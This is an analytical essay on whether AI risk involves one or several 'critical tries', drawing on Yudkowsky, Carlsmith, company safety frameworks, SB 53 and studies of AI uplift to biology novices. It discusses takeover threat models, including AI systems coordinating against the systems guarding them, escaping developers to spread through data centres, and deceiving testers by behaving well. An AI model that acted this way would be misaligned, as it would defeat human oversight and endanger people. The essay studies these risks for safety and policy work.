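# Separate critical thresholds for biological, cyber and autonomous-agency risks from AI

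## The idea of a single critical try

In debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), the "first critical try" is the first time a failure with an AI system would be unrecoverable. The phrase comes from work on alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do not choose to act against the people they serve. In most engineering, when something breaks, people find out why and fix it in the next version. The fear is that after some point in AI development, a failure would leave nobody able to do this.

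Humanity might face more than one such point, though writers on the subject usually describe a single one, which arrives when AI systems become able to take over the world. Long before then, an AI system might help someone start a pandemic, or disable the computers that hospitals and power grids depend on. If the harm in even one such case were permanent, the first critical try would come earlier than those writers assume.

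### Yudkowsky's claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the idea its best-known form in 2022 in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. The third item is that alignment has to work the first time anyone operates a system at a "dangerous" level of intelligence. Yudkowsky defines this as the level at which an unaligned system, once running, kills everybody on Earth.

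He then gives examples of systems that would qualify. One has the skill to build molecular machinery and permission to do so. Another lacks permission but can get onto the internet and pay a person to put the ingredients together. A system might also break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, understand people well enough to manipulate them reliably through any channel that reaches them, or improve itself until it could do such things. These examples draw on different skills, including engineering, hacking, persuasion and AI research, and any one of them is enough, so the single critical try already includes several alternative routes. Yudkowsky says little about this, apparently because he expects the skills to arrive together. Elsewhere in the list he remarks that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, since any method that handles red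 cars also handles blue cars.

Yudkowsky argues that a single try is much worse than several because people solve problems like alignment by failing repeatedly, and they could not try again after an AGI destroyed everything. He does not regard the problem as impossible. If people could go back four years each time this happened, he thinks they would find out within a century which ideas for alignment work. He also thinks waiting would not help, because other developers catch up. He guesses that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to.

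In the same item on his list, Yudkowsky grants that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, whose failures kill nobody. He questions whether this information carries over to the critical try, though he does not claim that all of it is useless. He expects some problems to appear only at high levels of intelligence, for instance when a system becomes able to deceive its testers by deliberately behaving well.

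Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, stressed this distinction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), and complained that Yudkowsky often moves from the weaker claim to the stronger. Christiano agrees that alignment must work on the first critical try, but he expects developers to learn a good deal beforehand from experiments, toy models of alignment failure and ordinary trial and error. He worries more that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky insists that having only one try is compatible with learning from earlier experiments.

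### Carlsmith's reading

It is hard to say exactly where a "dangerous level of intelligence" begins. In his 2024 essay "On first critical tries in AI alignment", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to say more exactly when the critical try would occur. He first sets aside senses of the phrase that give little reason for worry. Somebody who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical try of a kind, since a drinker killed by poisoned water cannot learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly fine. A critical try is therefore alarming only if there is also a fair chance of failure. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time. Carlsmith thinks the moon landing worked because the engineers had practised in conditions that were similar enough to the real ones and much less dangerous. The core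 of the worry about AI, as he understands it, is that such practice may not be available, perhaps because the systems would work against any attempt to discover their motives.

Carlsmith then places the try at the first point, if there is one, at which AIs hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an AI system, or a set of them, could disempower or kill all humans if it tried. From that point on, people's safety from takeover depends on the systems not choosing to attempt it, whereas any earlier attempt would fail. This threshold is much more definite than "dangerous", but it is still imprecise. Any given attempt has some probability of success, and Carlsmith concedes that there may be a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last, with no clear moment at which one of them acquires the advantage. People might not know that the critical try was under way. He also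 allows that further tries may follow the first, since a developer who safely handles one such system can then build a stronger one.

The advantage need not belong to a single system, and Carlsmith separates four types.

An AI agent has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. Copies that work towards the same goals count as one agent, so one example would be a system that copied and improved itself so fast that nothing else could oppose it. Carlsmith thinks people can avoid this case, and should try to, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each system.

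A set of agents has a coordination advantage if they would succeed by acting together and are able to coordinate. Suppose governments and companies rely on some AI systems to guard their networks, others to check the work of AI systems, and others to run weapons. If all these systems can agree to work together, the guards join the systems they were guarding against. Carlsmith thinks a coordination advantage is harder to avoid than a unilateral one, because the most likely way to keep one powerful system in check is to use more of them.

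A short-term correlation advantage exists when humans would lose power if a number of AI agents independently tried to seize it within a short period. A war might prompt such attempts without any bargain or communication between the agents, because it would improve the odds of success for many of them at once.

A long-term correlation advantage works the same way as a short-term one, but over a longer period. For example, one agent might escape from its developer and spread through data centres in one country, an unrelated agent might do the same in another country six months later, and people might fail to contain either of them or the ones that follow. The escapes don't have to happen as close together to cause a disaster. But people have more time to notice and correct each one, so Carlsmith thinks this type is easier to prevent than the short-term type.

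All four types concern takeover and depend on what AI systems choose to do. At the end of the essay, Carlsmith describes a different sort of critical try. He expects many arguments for the safety of particular systems, especially in the near term, to rest on the claim that the system could not do some dangerous thing even if it tried. Anyone who relies on such a claim to avoid catastrophe is making a critical try with respect to that claim. It seems to follow that a developer who releases a model in the belief that it cannot help anyone cause a pandemic is also making a critical try, provided that a pandemic could be unrecoverable. This would be true even if no AI system had a decisive strategic advantage or any motives.

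### Three hazard domains and two ways to fail

A hazard domain is a group of routes to large-scale harm that share the same means and defences. The three domains in this report are biology, cyber and autonomous agency. Autonomous agency is an AI system's ability to pursue goals, sustain itself and improve AI systems without human direction. AI developers already treat these domains separately when they set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability in one domain at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

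*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a set of such thresholds. A model crosses the biological threshold if its expert-level guidance would let a malicious non-expert produce a viable pandemic agent, or let an expert produce a new kind of biological threat. One of several markers for cyber risk is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Autonomous agency appears under two headings. One covers a model that can replace high-level machine learning researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The other covers a model that can keep itself running on the proceeds of cybercrime and make any number of copies of itself.

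Regulators divide the risks in a similar way. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI providers requires them always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

That list mixes two distinctions. Biology and cyber are means of doing harm, whereas loss of control is a way of failing, in which an AI system causes harm by acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Its counterpart is misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with an AI system's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates misuse from loss of control. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it places cyberattacks and biological risks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.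 Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malfunctions as AI systems failing or operating outside their intended parameters.

Biological and cyber risks can arise from loss of control as well as misuse, and autonomous agency can be misused. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) works through a fictional scenario in which loss of control leads to a biological catastrophe: a superintelligent AI system makes biological weapons, builds drones and wipes out humanity. The system would not have to intend this result, only to be competent enough to make and carry out the plans that lead to it. Under the self-replication threshold quoted above, somebody gives the model access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and prompts it to sustain itself. A person who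 did that with criminal intent would be misusing autonomous agency.

The difference affects what a critical try tests. It tests alignment when the danger is loss of control. With misuse, a perfectly obedient model may be the whole problem, because it does what a murderous user asks. Safety then depends on who can access the model, what it refuses to do, and how well the world can contain an outbreak or restore a network. Applying the idea to misuse does in a sense change the subject, since Yudkowsky and Carlsmith were writing about alignment. But the reason for caring about a first critical try was that nobody gets to recover from the failure, and that reason holds equally well when the failure begins with a person.

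### The argument for several tries

These distinctions make it possible to state the case against a single critical try as an argument with four premises.

1. The hazard domains need different capabilities.
2. At least one domain could yield an unrecoverable outcome (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to correct its course) without general takeover ability.
3. AI systems cross the thresholds in the different domains at different times.
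4. People can survive an earlier crossing, and it teaches them something about later ones.

The conclusion is that there are several critical tries rather than one. Only one of them can be first, and Carlsmith already allows for a series of takeover tries. The new point is that the first try may be of a different kind, with different stakes and defences, and that the takeover try may come later.

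The argument depends mostly on whether an outcome could be unrecoverable even if AI lacks the ability to take over. If not, then nothing before takeover counts as a critical try, however terrible it may be, and the usual account stands. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the familiar argument that an engineered pathogen could spread across the world before anyone mounted an effective defence, that attackers have the advantage over defenders, and that the result could threaten humanity's existence. Christiano, however, considers deliberate disempowerment by AI systems much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technologies. His ranking does not refute the premise, since the less likely disaster may still be likely enough to matter. But it does raise the same problem as the bottle of water example, because if the chance that a pandemic would be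 unrecoverable is negligible, releasing a biologically capable model is a critical try only in the sense that taking a sip is one.

The claim that the domains need different capabilities seems easier to accept. Separate thresholds are weak evidence for it, because they show only that developers find it prudent to measure each domain by itself. The uneven performance of current AI is better evidence. IISD reports the finding that leading systems may do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Yudkowsky's remark about red and blue cars counts against the claim. But the argument could hold even if he were right, because it requires only that systems reach the thresholds one after another. That would still happen if all three domains drew on one general ability but needed different amounts of it.

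The time between thresholds therefore matters more than whether the skills are separate, and it is not enough for one threshold to be crossed before another. If the first model able to take over arrived a week after the first biologically dangerous one, there would nominally be two tries but in practice hardly more than one. Some evidence suggests that the domains develop at different rates. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* records that in 2025 several companies released models with heightened safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Criminals, by contrast, already actively use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. Neither fact shows that anyone has yet crossed a threshold at which failure would have been unrecoverable.

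The premise about surviving and learning combines two claims. A later try requires survival but not learning, which instead affects whether having several tries is good news. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* imagines a series of asteroids on course for Earth. People see the first ten years ahead, and it is small enough for nuclear weapons to stop. The next is similar but comes with only six months' warning, and the one after that is too big for all the world's nuclear weapons to stop. People get a single try at each asteroid, and success with one does not remove the crucial difficulty of the next. If the hazard domains are like the asteroids, several tries mean more occasions for ruin with little gain in skill. The domains may be less alike than asteroids in some respects and more alike in others. What developers learn in biology about testing models and guarding their weights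 could well help them with autonomous agency, though what they learn about vaccines could not.

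## Unrecoverable outcomes and official critical levels

The case for several critical tries depends on a fairly strict definition of "unrecoverable" that excludes most disasters, including some that would be worse than anything in living memory. Companies and legislators usually use "critical" and similar words to mean something much milder.

### What makes an outcome unrecoverable

Philosophers who study existential risk define the worst outcomes by their effect on the whole future. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) calls a risk existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy its potential for desirable development permanently and drastically. Bostrom describes four ways this could happen. Humanity could go extinct, survive without ever reaching technological maturity, reach it in a badly flawed form that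 nobody can later improve, or reach it in good shape and then lose everything. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation that people never recover from, and a dystopia that they can never leave. Ord counts potential as destroyed even when a remote chance of recovery remains. This seems right, because hardly anyone could ever show that the chance was exactly zero.

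For critical tries, the important question is the narrower one of whether people could still find out what went wrong after a failure and do something about it. An unrecoverable outcome is therefore human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to correct its course. This definition usually gives the same answer as Bostrom's and Ord's, but not always. If AI systems replaced humanity and built a splendid civilisation, Bostrom's definition might not class this as an existential catastrophe, since intelligent life from Earth would continue, but it would still be human extinction. If AI systems took power permanently and ruled kindly, humanity might fulfil much of its potential, but people could do nothing if the rulers later turned out to be less kind than they had seemed. Both outcomes are unrecoverable, whether or not they are bad, because people would have no second attempt.

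Yudkowsky gives a small-scale example of losing the ability to correct mistakes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. In November 1982, NASA engineers sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander on Mars, to look after its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and after that the lander could receive no more updates. The engineers could have worked on a weakening battery from Earth, but without the antenna they could no longer work on any fault. To correct its mistakes, humanity similarly needs enough living people, the knowledge to rebuild, institutions that can act on a problem, and physical control over the means of doing so. A disaster may kill hundreds of millions of people and leave all of these in place.

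### Five test cases

A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would cause about 800 million deaths, more than fifty times the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19. Nearly everything that humanity knows would still survive with the other nine-tenths. Ord points out that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe without ending European civilisation, though the comparison is imperfect because medieval villages grew most of their own food and modern cities rely on long supply chains. A pandemic of this size might also lead to war, or leave governments too weak to handle the next danger. It is probably what Ord calls a "risk factor", something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one. It would not meet the definition of an existential catastrophe unless something worse followed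 from it.

The answer is less clear for an engineered organism that can live in the environment without human hosts and that nothing in nature keeps in check. An ordinary epidemic slows down as people become immune or avoid one another, but this organism would not, so people could not wait for it to pass. Recovery would depend on finding a countermeasure, or at least keeping enough protected places going to rebuild from. If people could do neither, the outcome would be unrecoverable even if it took decades to unfold. Scientists would be working on the problem throughout those decades and governments might still function, so there might be no particular date on which the failure became final. But the try would have taken place when the organism was released, because that was the last chance to keep it out of the environment.

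A power failure lasting several months would stop water pumps, fuel deliveries and hospitals, and could kill a very large number of people in the affected countries. But engineers would still know how to build a grid, and undamaged regions could send equipment. A blackout comes closer to the definition if it also disables the means of repair, as the Viking update did. Factories need electricity to make replacement parts for the grid, and if the failure were worldwide, no undamaged region could send help. People lived without electricity for nearly all of history, but never with a population of eight billion. Without some account of how the failure would become permanent, a blackout counts as a disaster that civilisation would survive.

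Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can take them back once other people have copies. This is as true of a harmless model as of a dangerous one, so we can't infer much about the stakes from irreversibility alone. A commenter on *Irretrievability* makes a similar point with an imaginary computer virus built around a language model. The virus spreads to so many machines that removing it would mean searching the world for every computer with enough memory to run it. People could never undo its spread, but they might live with it indefinitely, much as they do with ordinary malware. Publishing a model's weights becomes a critical try only if people could use the model to cause an unrecoverable outcome.

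A takeover by AI systems meets the definition even if nobody dies, provided that it is permanent. People might live in comfort but have no way to change how the systems govern them. If some of them could later regain control, the takeover would be terrible but recoverable. The same distinction applies to a human dictator who uses AI to hold power. The outcome is recoverable if he could be overthrown or his regime might soften after his death, but probably unrecoverable if his AI systems could enforce his wishes forever.

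### The power to destroy and the power to take over

The decisive strategic advantage that Carlsmith describes could be an ability either to kill all humans or to disempower them, and an AI system might have one ability without the other. It might be able to kill everyone but not to govern people or keep itself running afterwards. A system that ran a country's army and ministries might be able to seize power there and then elsewhere, even if it had no means of killing all humans.

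An AI system may have little use for the power to destroy humanity without the power to take over. AI systems depend on people to make their chips, cool and repair the buildings that house them, and staff the power stations that supply them. If everyone died, the power would fail before long and the system would stop. To outlast humanity, it would need a replacement workforce, presumably robots able to mine, manufacture and build more robots. Whatever the system wanted, it could usually get more of it by keeping people alive until it had that workforce. On this argument, an ability to destroy without an ability to take over is dangerous mainly because people might misuse it, make threats with it or set it off in error.

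The argument assumes that a system has goals for the future and must keep running to achieve them. Most goals are like that, since a system can achieve little once it is switched off. But a system would have less to lose if it expected its developer to replace it the next day, or if it only cared about some event in the coming week. Such a system would lack the reason that holds others back from killing everyone, though it would not have a positive reason to do so.

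A system could also depend on people without needing all eight billion of them. It might calculate that a few million could run the power stations and chip factories, and that the rest were a source of opposition. Acting on this would be risky, because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries and through firms whose specialised skills few others have, so the system might kill the people who knew how to keep it going. Still, a system's dependence on people makes extinction less likely more than it does mass killing followed by the enslavement of the survivors, which would also be unrecoverable if it lasted.

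Threats make it harder to separate the power to destroy from the power to take over. If governments believed that an AI system could release a lethal pathogen and was prepared to do so, they might give in to its demands until it controlled everything it needed. Its power to destroy would then have given it the power to take over, so it would have had Carlsmith's advantage all along. The system would have difficulty making the threat credible, because carrying it out would also destroy the system. States with nuclear weapons face the same difficulty, yet they have based their security on threats that would be suicidal to carry out. A system could also begin with a smaller attack that it would survive. But it would have to prevent anyone from switching it off after the first demand, and a system that can do that already has some of what it needs for a takeover.

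Whatever its incentives, a system might still make mistakes, such as overestimating what its robots can do or releasing something it wrongly expected to stay contained. So the argument is a decent reason to doubt that a competent system with long-term goals would deliberately kill everyone while it still needed people, but it is much less reassuring about systems that are incompetent, desperate or working for somebody else.

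Nearly all people would also lose by killing everyone, but this rules out misuse only if it holds for every person with access to the ability. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 after trying to produce biological weapons. It had money and trained scientists. Historians may disagree about whether its leaders wanted everyone dead, but an argument about what most people stand to gain would not have predicted their behaviour. Copies of an AI model share roughly the same motives, which a developer can at least try to study before release, but no developer can study the motives of everyone who will use the model. Destructive abilities therefore seem more dangerous when people have them than when an AI system does, as long as the system still needs people.

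### Lethality and novelty

A critical try also has to be a try, and it is hard to say which events qualify. In the discussion below *Irretrievability*, a commenter whom others call Matthew asked whether humanity has more than one shot at any extinction problem. Extinction is always irreversible, so if "one-shot" means only this, he argued, calling AI a one-shot extinction problem adds nothing to calling it an extinction problem. He also doubted that anyone could say what counts as the first try. If deflecting a small asteroid counts, then a large asteroid that arrives later is not a one-shot problem, which seems wrong. By similar reasoning, humanity made its first try at surviving AI in 2019, with the language model GPT-2.

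One reply defined a critical try as an attempt that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. Under this definition, an asteroid may pose only a time limit, because if it is far enough away, people can launch another mission after the first fails. A shield built close to Earth is different because its builders find out whether it works only when the asteroid arrives. The distinction between a time limit and a critical try seems to be the most useful one in the exchange. In an ordinary epidemic, health authorities can try one measure after another while time remains, but the release of an organism that no later measure could stop would immediately end their chances to try again.

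Another commenter called a try more "firsty" the less it resembles all previous tries combined, and defined a one-shot problem as a fairly firsty try that is likely to kill humanity. Surviving many earlier tries therefore doesn't guarantee surviving the next one, which may be both lethal and new in some crucial respect. The commenter also thought that humanity could face a series of one-shot problems, as in the example of the successive asteroids.

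Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reached much the same view in the thread and described novelty as a matter of degree. The first rocket into orbit, launched when nothing had yet reached space, is close to one extreme, and a capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts to the International Space Station and back is close to the other. He expects several first critical tries, because each generation of AI systems will help to build the next and could go wrong in a new way. He also thinks people can remove either half of the problem, by running realistic tests beforehand so that a try is less of a first, or by using monitoring and redundancy so that its failure is less than catastrophic.

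Kokotajlo calls a try critical if its failure would be unacceptable, and one of his examples is an inventor whose invention explodes and kills him. The failure is final for the inventor, but other people can learn from it. Yudkowsky treats the loss of Mars Observer, a NASA probe, in a similar way. The mission was one-shot for the managers and scientists who had staked part of their careers on it, but not for humanity. The term "critical" is therefore unclear unless a writer says whom the failure would be critical for. A company may reasonably call a level of AI capability critical when failure would kill a few thousand people, as long as nobody takes this to mean that humanity would get no second attempt.

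Another drawback of novelty as a test is that people often learn only afterwards which differences were important. The best guess about Mars Observer is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had vacuum chambers and experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced those exact conditions. An AI developer would have the same difficulty judging how closely a new model resembled those that people had already survived. In the thread, alignment researcher Sam Marks avoided the need for a sharp boundary by saying that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. On his view, people can reduce this probability by preparing with weaker systems. How much they can reduce it is a separate question from whether the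 try is critical.

### What "critical" means officially

AI companies define their capability thresholds in published frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open up unprecedented new ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, and another for AI research. Google's Frontier Safety Framework (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, has critical capability levels, where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and tracked levels, where the harm would be significant but not severe.

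Two sources outside the companies give figures. Karnofsky (2024) proposed six "tripwires" in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute. Tripwires are capabilities that would oblige a developer to have strong safeguards in place or delay its work. He observed that companies had published their own levels with little explanation of how they arrived at them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk and requires large AI developers to publish how they manage it. The table leaves out manipulation and persuasion, for which Google and Karnofsky also set levels.

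| | Biology | Cyber | Autonomous agency | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
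| OpenAI: Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or creates a threat without human involvement | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human involvement | Fully automates AI research | The same |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2: helps more expert groups with novel ones | No formal threshold | Fits two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | For CB-2, damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
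| Google | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to do the same | Has substantially sped up AI progress, or can automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Severe harm |
| Karnofsky | Guides a nonexpert to a catastrophic weapon, or makes a state programme's weapons far more damaging | Dramatically strengthens a state programme's operations, or speeds up the discovery or use of valuable flaws | Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | A substantial likelihood of over $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of over $100 billion |
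| SB 53 | Gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Evades the control of its developer or user | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |

The column for autonomous agency covers both the ability to speed up or automate AI research and the ability to escape human control. All the company levels in it, and Karnofsky's tripwire, concern AI research. Only SB 53 names escape from control directly, though Google has a tracked level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that nobody can rule out their significantly undermining human control. OpenAI studies self-replication as a research category but sets no High or Critical level for it, so a model that could copy itself across the internet and keep itself running would not cross an OpenAI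 threshold for that reason alone. Karnofsky says he chose AI research because it can serve as a proxy or early warning for other kinds of autonomous work.

These documents pay some attention to whether harm is reversible. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk is that the severe harm would either happen suddenly or have no feasible remedy, so a sudden disaster that people could recover from would meet this criterion. Anthropic has a threshold for widely trusted systems with extensive access that could commit sabotage, irreversibly raising the odds of a later global catastrophe. This threshold is probably closer to the idea of a critical try than anything in the table, although it concerns an irreversible increase in risk, and the catastrophe itself might never happen.

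Google considers recovery mainly when deciding how hard developers should work to prevent model theft. For biology, it cites the difficulty of building defences against some threats. For cyber, it expects automated defence and social adaptation to help, and judges that higher security would probably hold back innovation too much. It still recommends the same level of security for both, because the people whom a biologically capable model would help most are unlikely to be good at stealing one. Google reserves its strictest recommendation for a model that could automate AI research, because somebody with enough computing power could use it to quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities, perhaps with no effective defence available.

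### Why reaching an official level is not yet a critical try

The official levels are far below an unrecoverable outcome. The smallest incident that SB 53 covers involves about 50 deaths, and the world population of about eight billion is 160 million times that. The population is also more than a million times OpenAI's floor of thousands of deaths. COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, which is roughly 300,000 times the SB 53 minimum but only about 1/530 of the world population. Among the official levels in the table, CB-2 has the stated harm closest to extinction. Karnofsky's larger figure, 100 billion dollars, is less than a thousandth of annual world economic output.

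These ratios give a sense of scale, but they don't measure how hard it would be to get from the smaller harm to the larger one. A disease that kills a hundred people may kill a million if it spreads well enough, but the last few million people, on islands and in other remote places, may be harder to reach than the first several billion.

A model can also meet a critical level before anyone has made a try, because the level describes what the model could do without safeguards. The model may still be in a laboratory. For biological and cyber misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only before outside users get access. For its AI research levels, it also requires them for risky internal use, since a model doing research inside the company could cause harm before any release. The try begins when people are exposed to the danger, which may be long after the developer has measured the capability,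 or before the developer has noticed it.

Google also expects to keep learning after a model reaches a critical level. It may still sell the model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Its reviewers may consider how often similar models have caused incidents, how bad those incidents were, and whether another company already offers the same capability with weaker safeguards. People normally manage dangerous technology this way, and it works when there are survivors to record the failures. An unrecoverable outcome leaves no such record. Karnofsky similarly relies on adaptation when he looks for threats that would remain very damaging even after society responded. If AI made fraud much easier, for example, banks might improve their detection after the early cases and prevent most of the damage, so fraud would make a poor tripwire.

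Even so, the official levels are not evidence that the stakes are low. OpenAI's figure and the one in SB 53 are minimums, so they don't limit how bad the worst case could be. A model crosses the biological threshold if it helps novices make a weapon capable of killing thousands, but also if it helps them start a pandemic nobody can stop. The companies that released models with heightened biological safeguards in 2025 added them because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which leaves open how much harm might result. The fact that people survived those releases doesn't show that the stakes were low either, because people can survive a critical try, and probably would if the chance of failure was small.

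An unrecoverable outcome might come from a model that falls short of an official critical level. Google's critical level for biology covers help to actors with low to medium resources. A model could be of little use to them and still give a well-funded team of experts the one thing the team lacks. Karnofsky's separate tripwire for state programmes would cover some of these cases. But a developer that tested only whether novices could follow the model's instructions might find nothing alarming.

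Google's reliance on expected harm adds a further complication, because expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A model with a one-in-ten chance of contributing to 80,000 deaths adds 8,000 expected deaths, and so does a model with a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to the death of everyone. A threshold based on expected deaths would treat the two models alike, even though humanity would recover from the first disaster and not from the second.

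## Biology as the strongest case for an early unrecoverable threshold

Of the three domains, biology offers the most plausible route to an unrecoverable outcome that does not require anyone to take over the world. Pathogens reproduce, so a released pathogen could keep killing people even if the person who released it held no territory, had no working computers or was dead.

A disaster of this kind involving AI would still take several steps. An AI system would have to give real help with biology, and somebody who wanted to cause mass death would have to use it. They would have to make the agent and get it to spread. Then every response would have to fail for the loss to become permanent. Researchers have run experiments on the first step and have some historical evidence about the second, but they can only argue about the last, which determines whether a biological disaster would be a critical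 try.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence on whether AI helps untrained people in a laboratory, a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. A random 77 of them could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks they attempted five tasks that together model the making of a virus, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them any techniques or told them which materials they needed, and the staff who judged their work did not know who had used AI.

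Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent both with AI modestly reducing the success rate and with AI more than doubling it.

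The main result is weak evidence because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial gives some reason to doubt that mid-2025 models gave novices the skills of virologists, but it was too small to distinguish a moderate benefit from none. It also left out work an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project.

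*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people get from practice rather than reading, only partly explains the result. Some people had taken the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on such knowledge. The analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the policy institute RAND, used the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks to study a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer, choosing the right components and method for one of the tasks. The original paper counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made poor manual skill look like the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong components and then used them. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished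 the task.

That figure is probably too high for novices in general, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the models' advice was evidently part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Other SecureBio scientists distrust attackers' inexperience as a safeguard. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Machines may also eventually supply some of the skill. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and operate the equipment. People still built and stocked the laboratory and dealt with some of the breakdowns, and Turner cautions that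 the work doesn't show that a novice could do anything dangerous there.

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology training problems from eight sets of test questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had worked without AI and had at most half an hour per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

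The two studies are compatible because one measured the accuracy of answers and the other measured whether people could do the work. An attacker would need both accurate answers and the ability to act on them. A separate review by Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, is largely about the gap between what such tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk (*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, 2026).

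Both studies used models that are now well over a year old. They can show that a high test score does not guarantee success in the laboratory, which may also be true of newer models, but not how much a novice would gain from a model of late 2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. For a model without safeguards, the true figure is now probably higher than 1.4. It might be lower for an ordinary member of the public, who would face safety filters that the participants did not and that developers have since made stricter.

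### Help for experts

The evidence that AI helps trained biologists is more recent and, in some ways, more worrying. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model the company released to selected partners in June, treats it as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel weapon and materially improve the team's chances. The model fell short of CB-2 mainly because it was poor at coming up with original ideas and recovering from serious errors.

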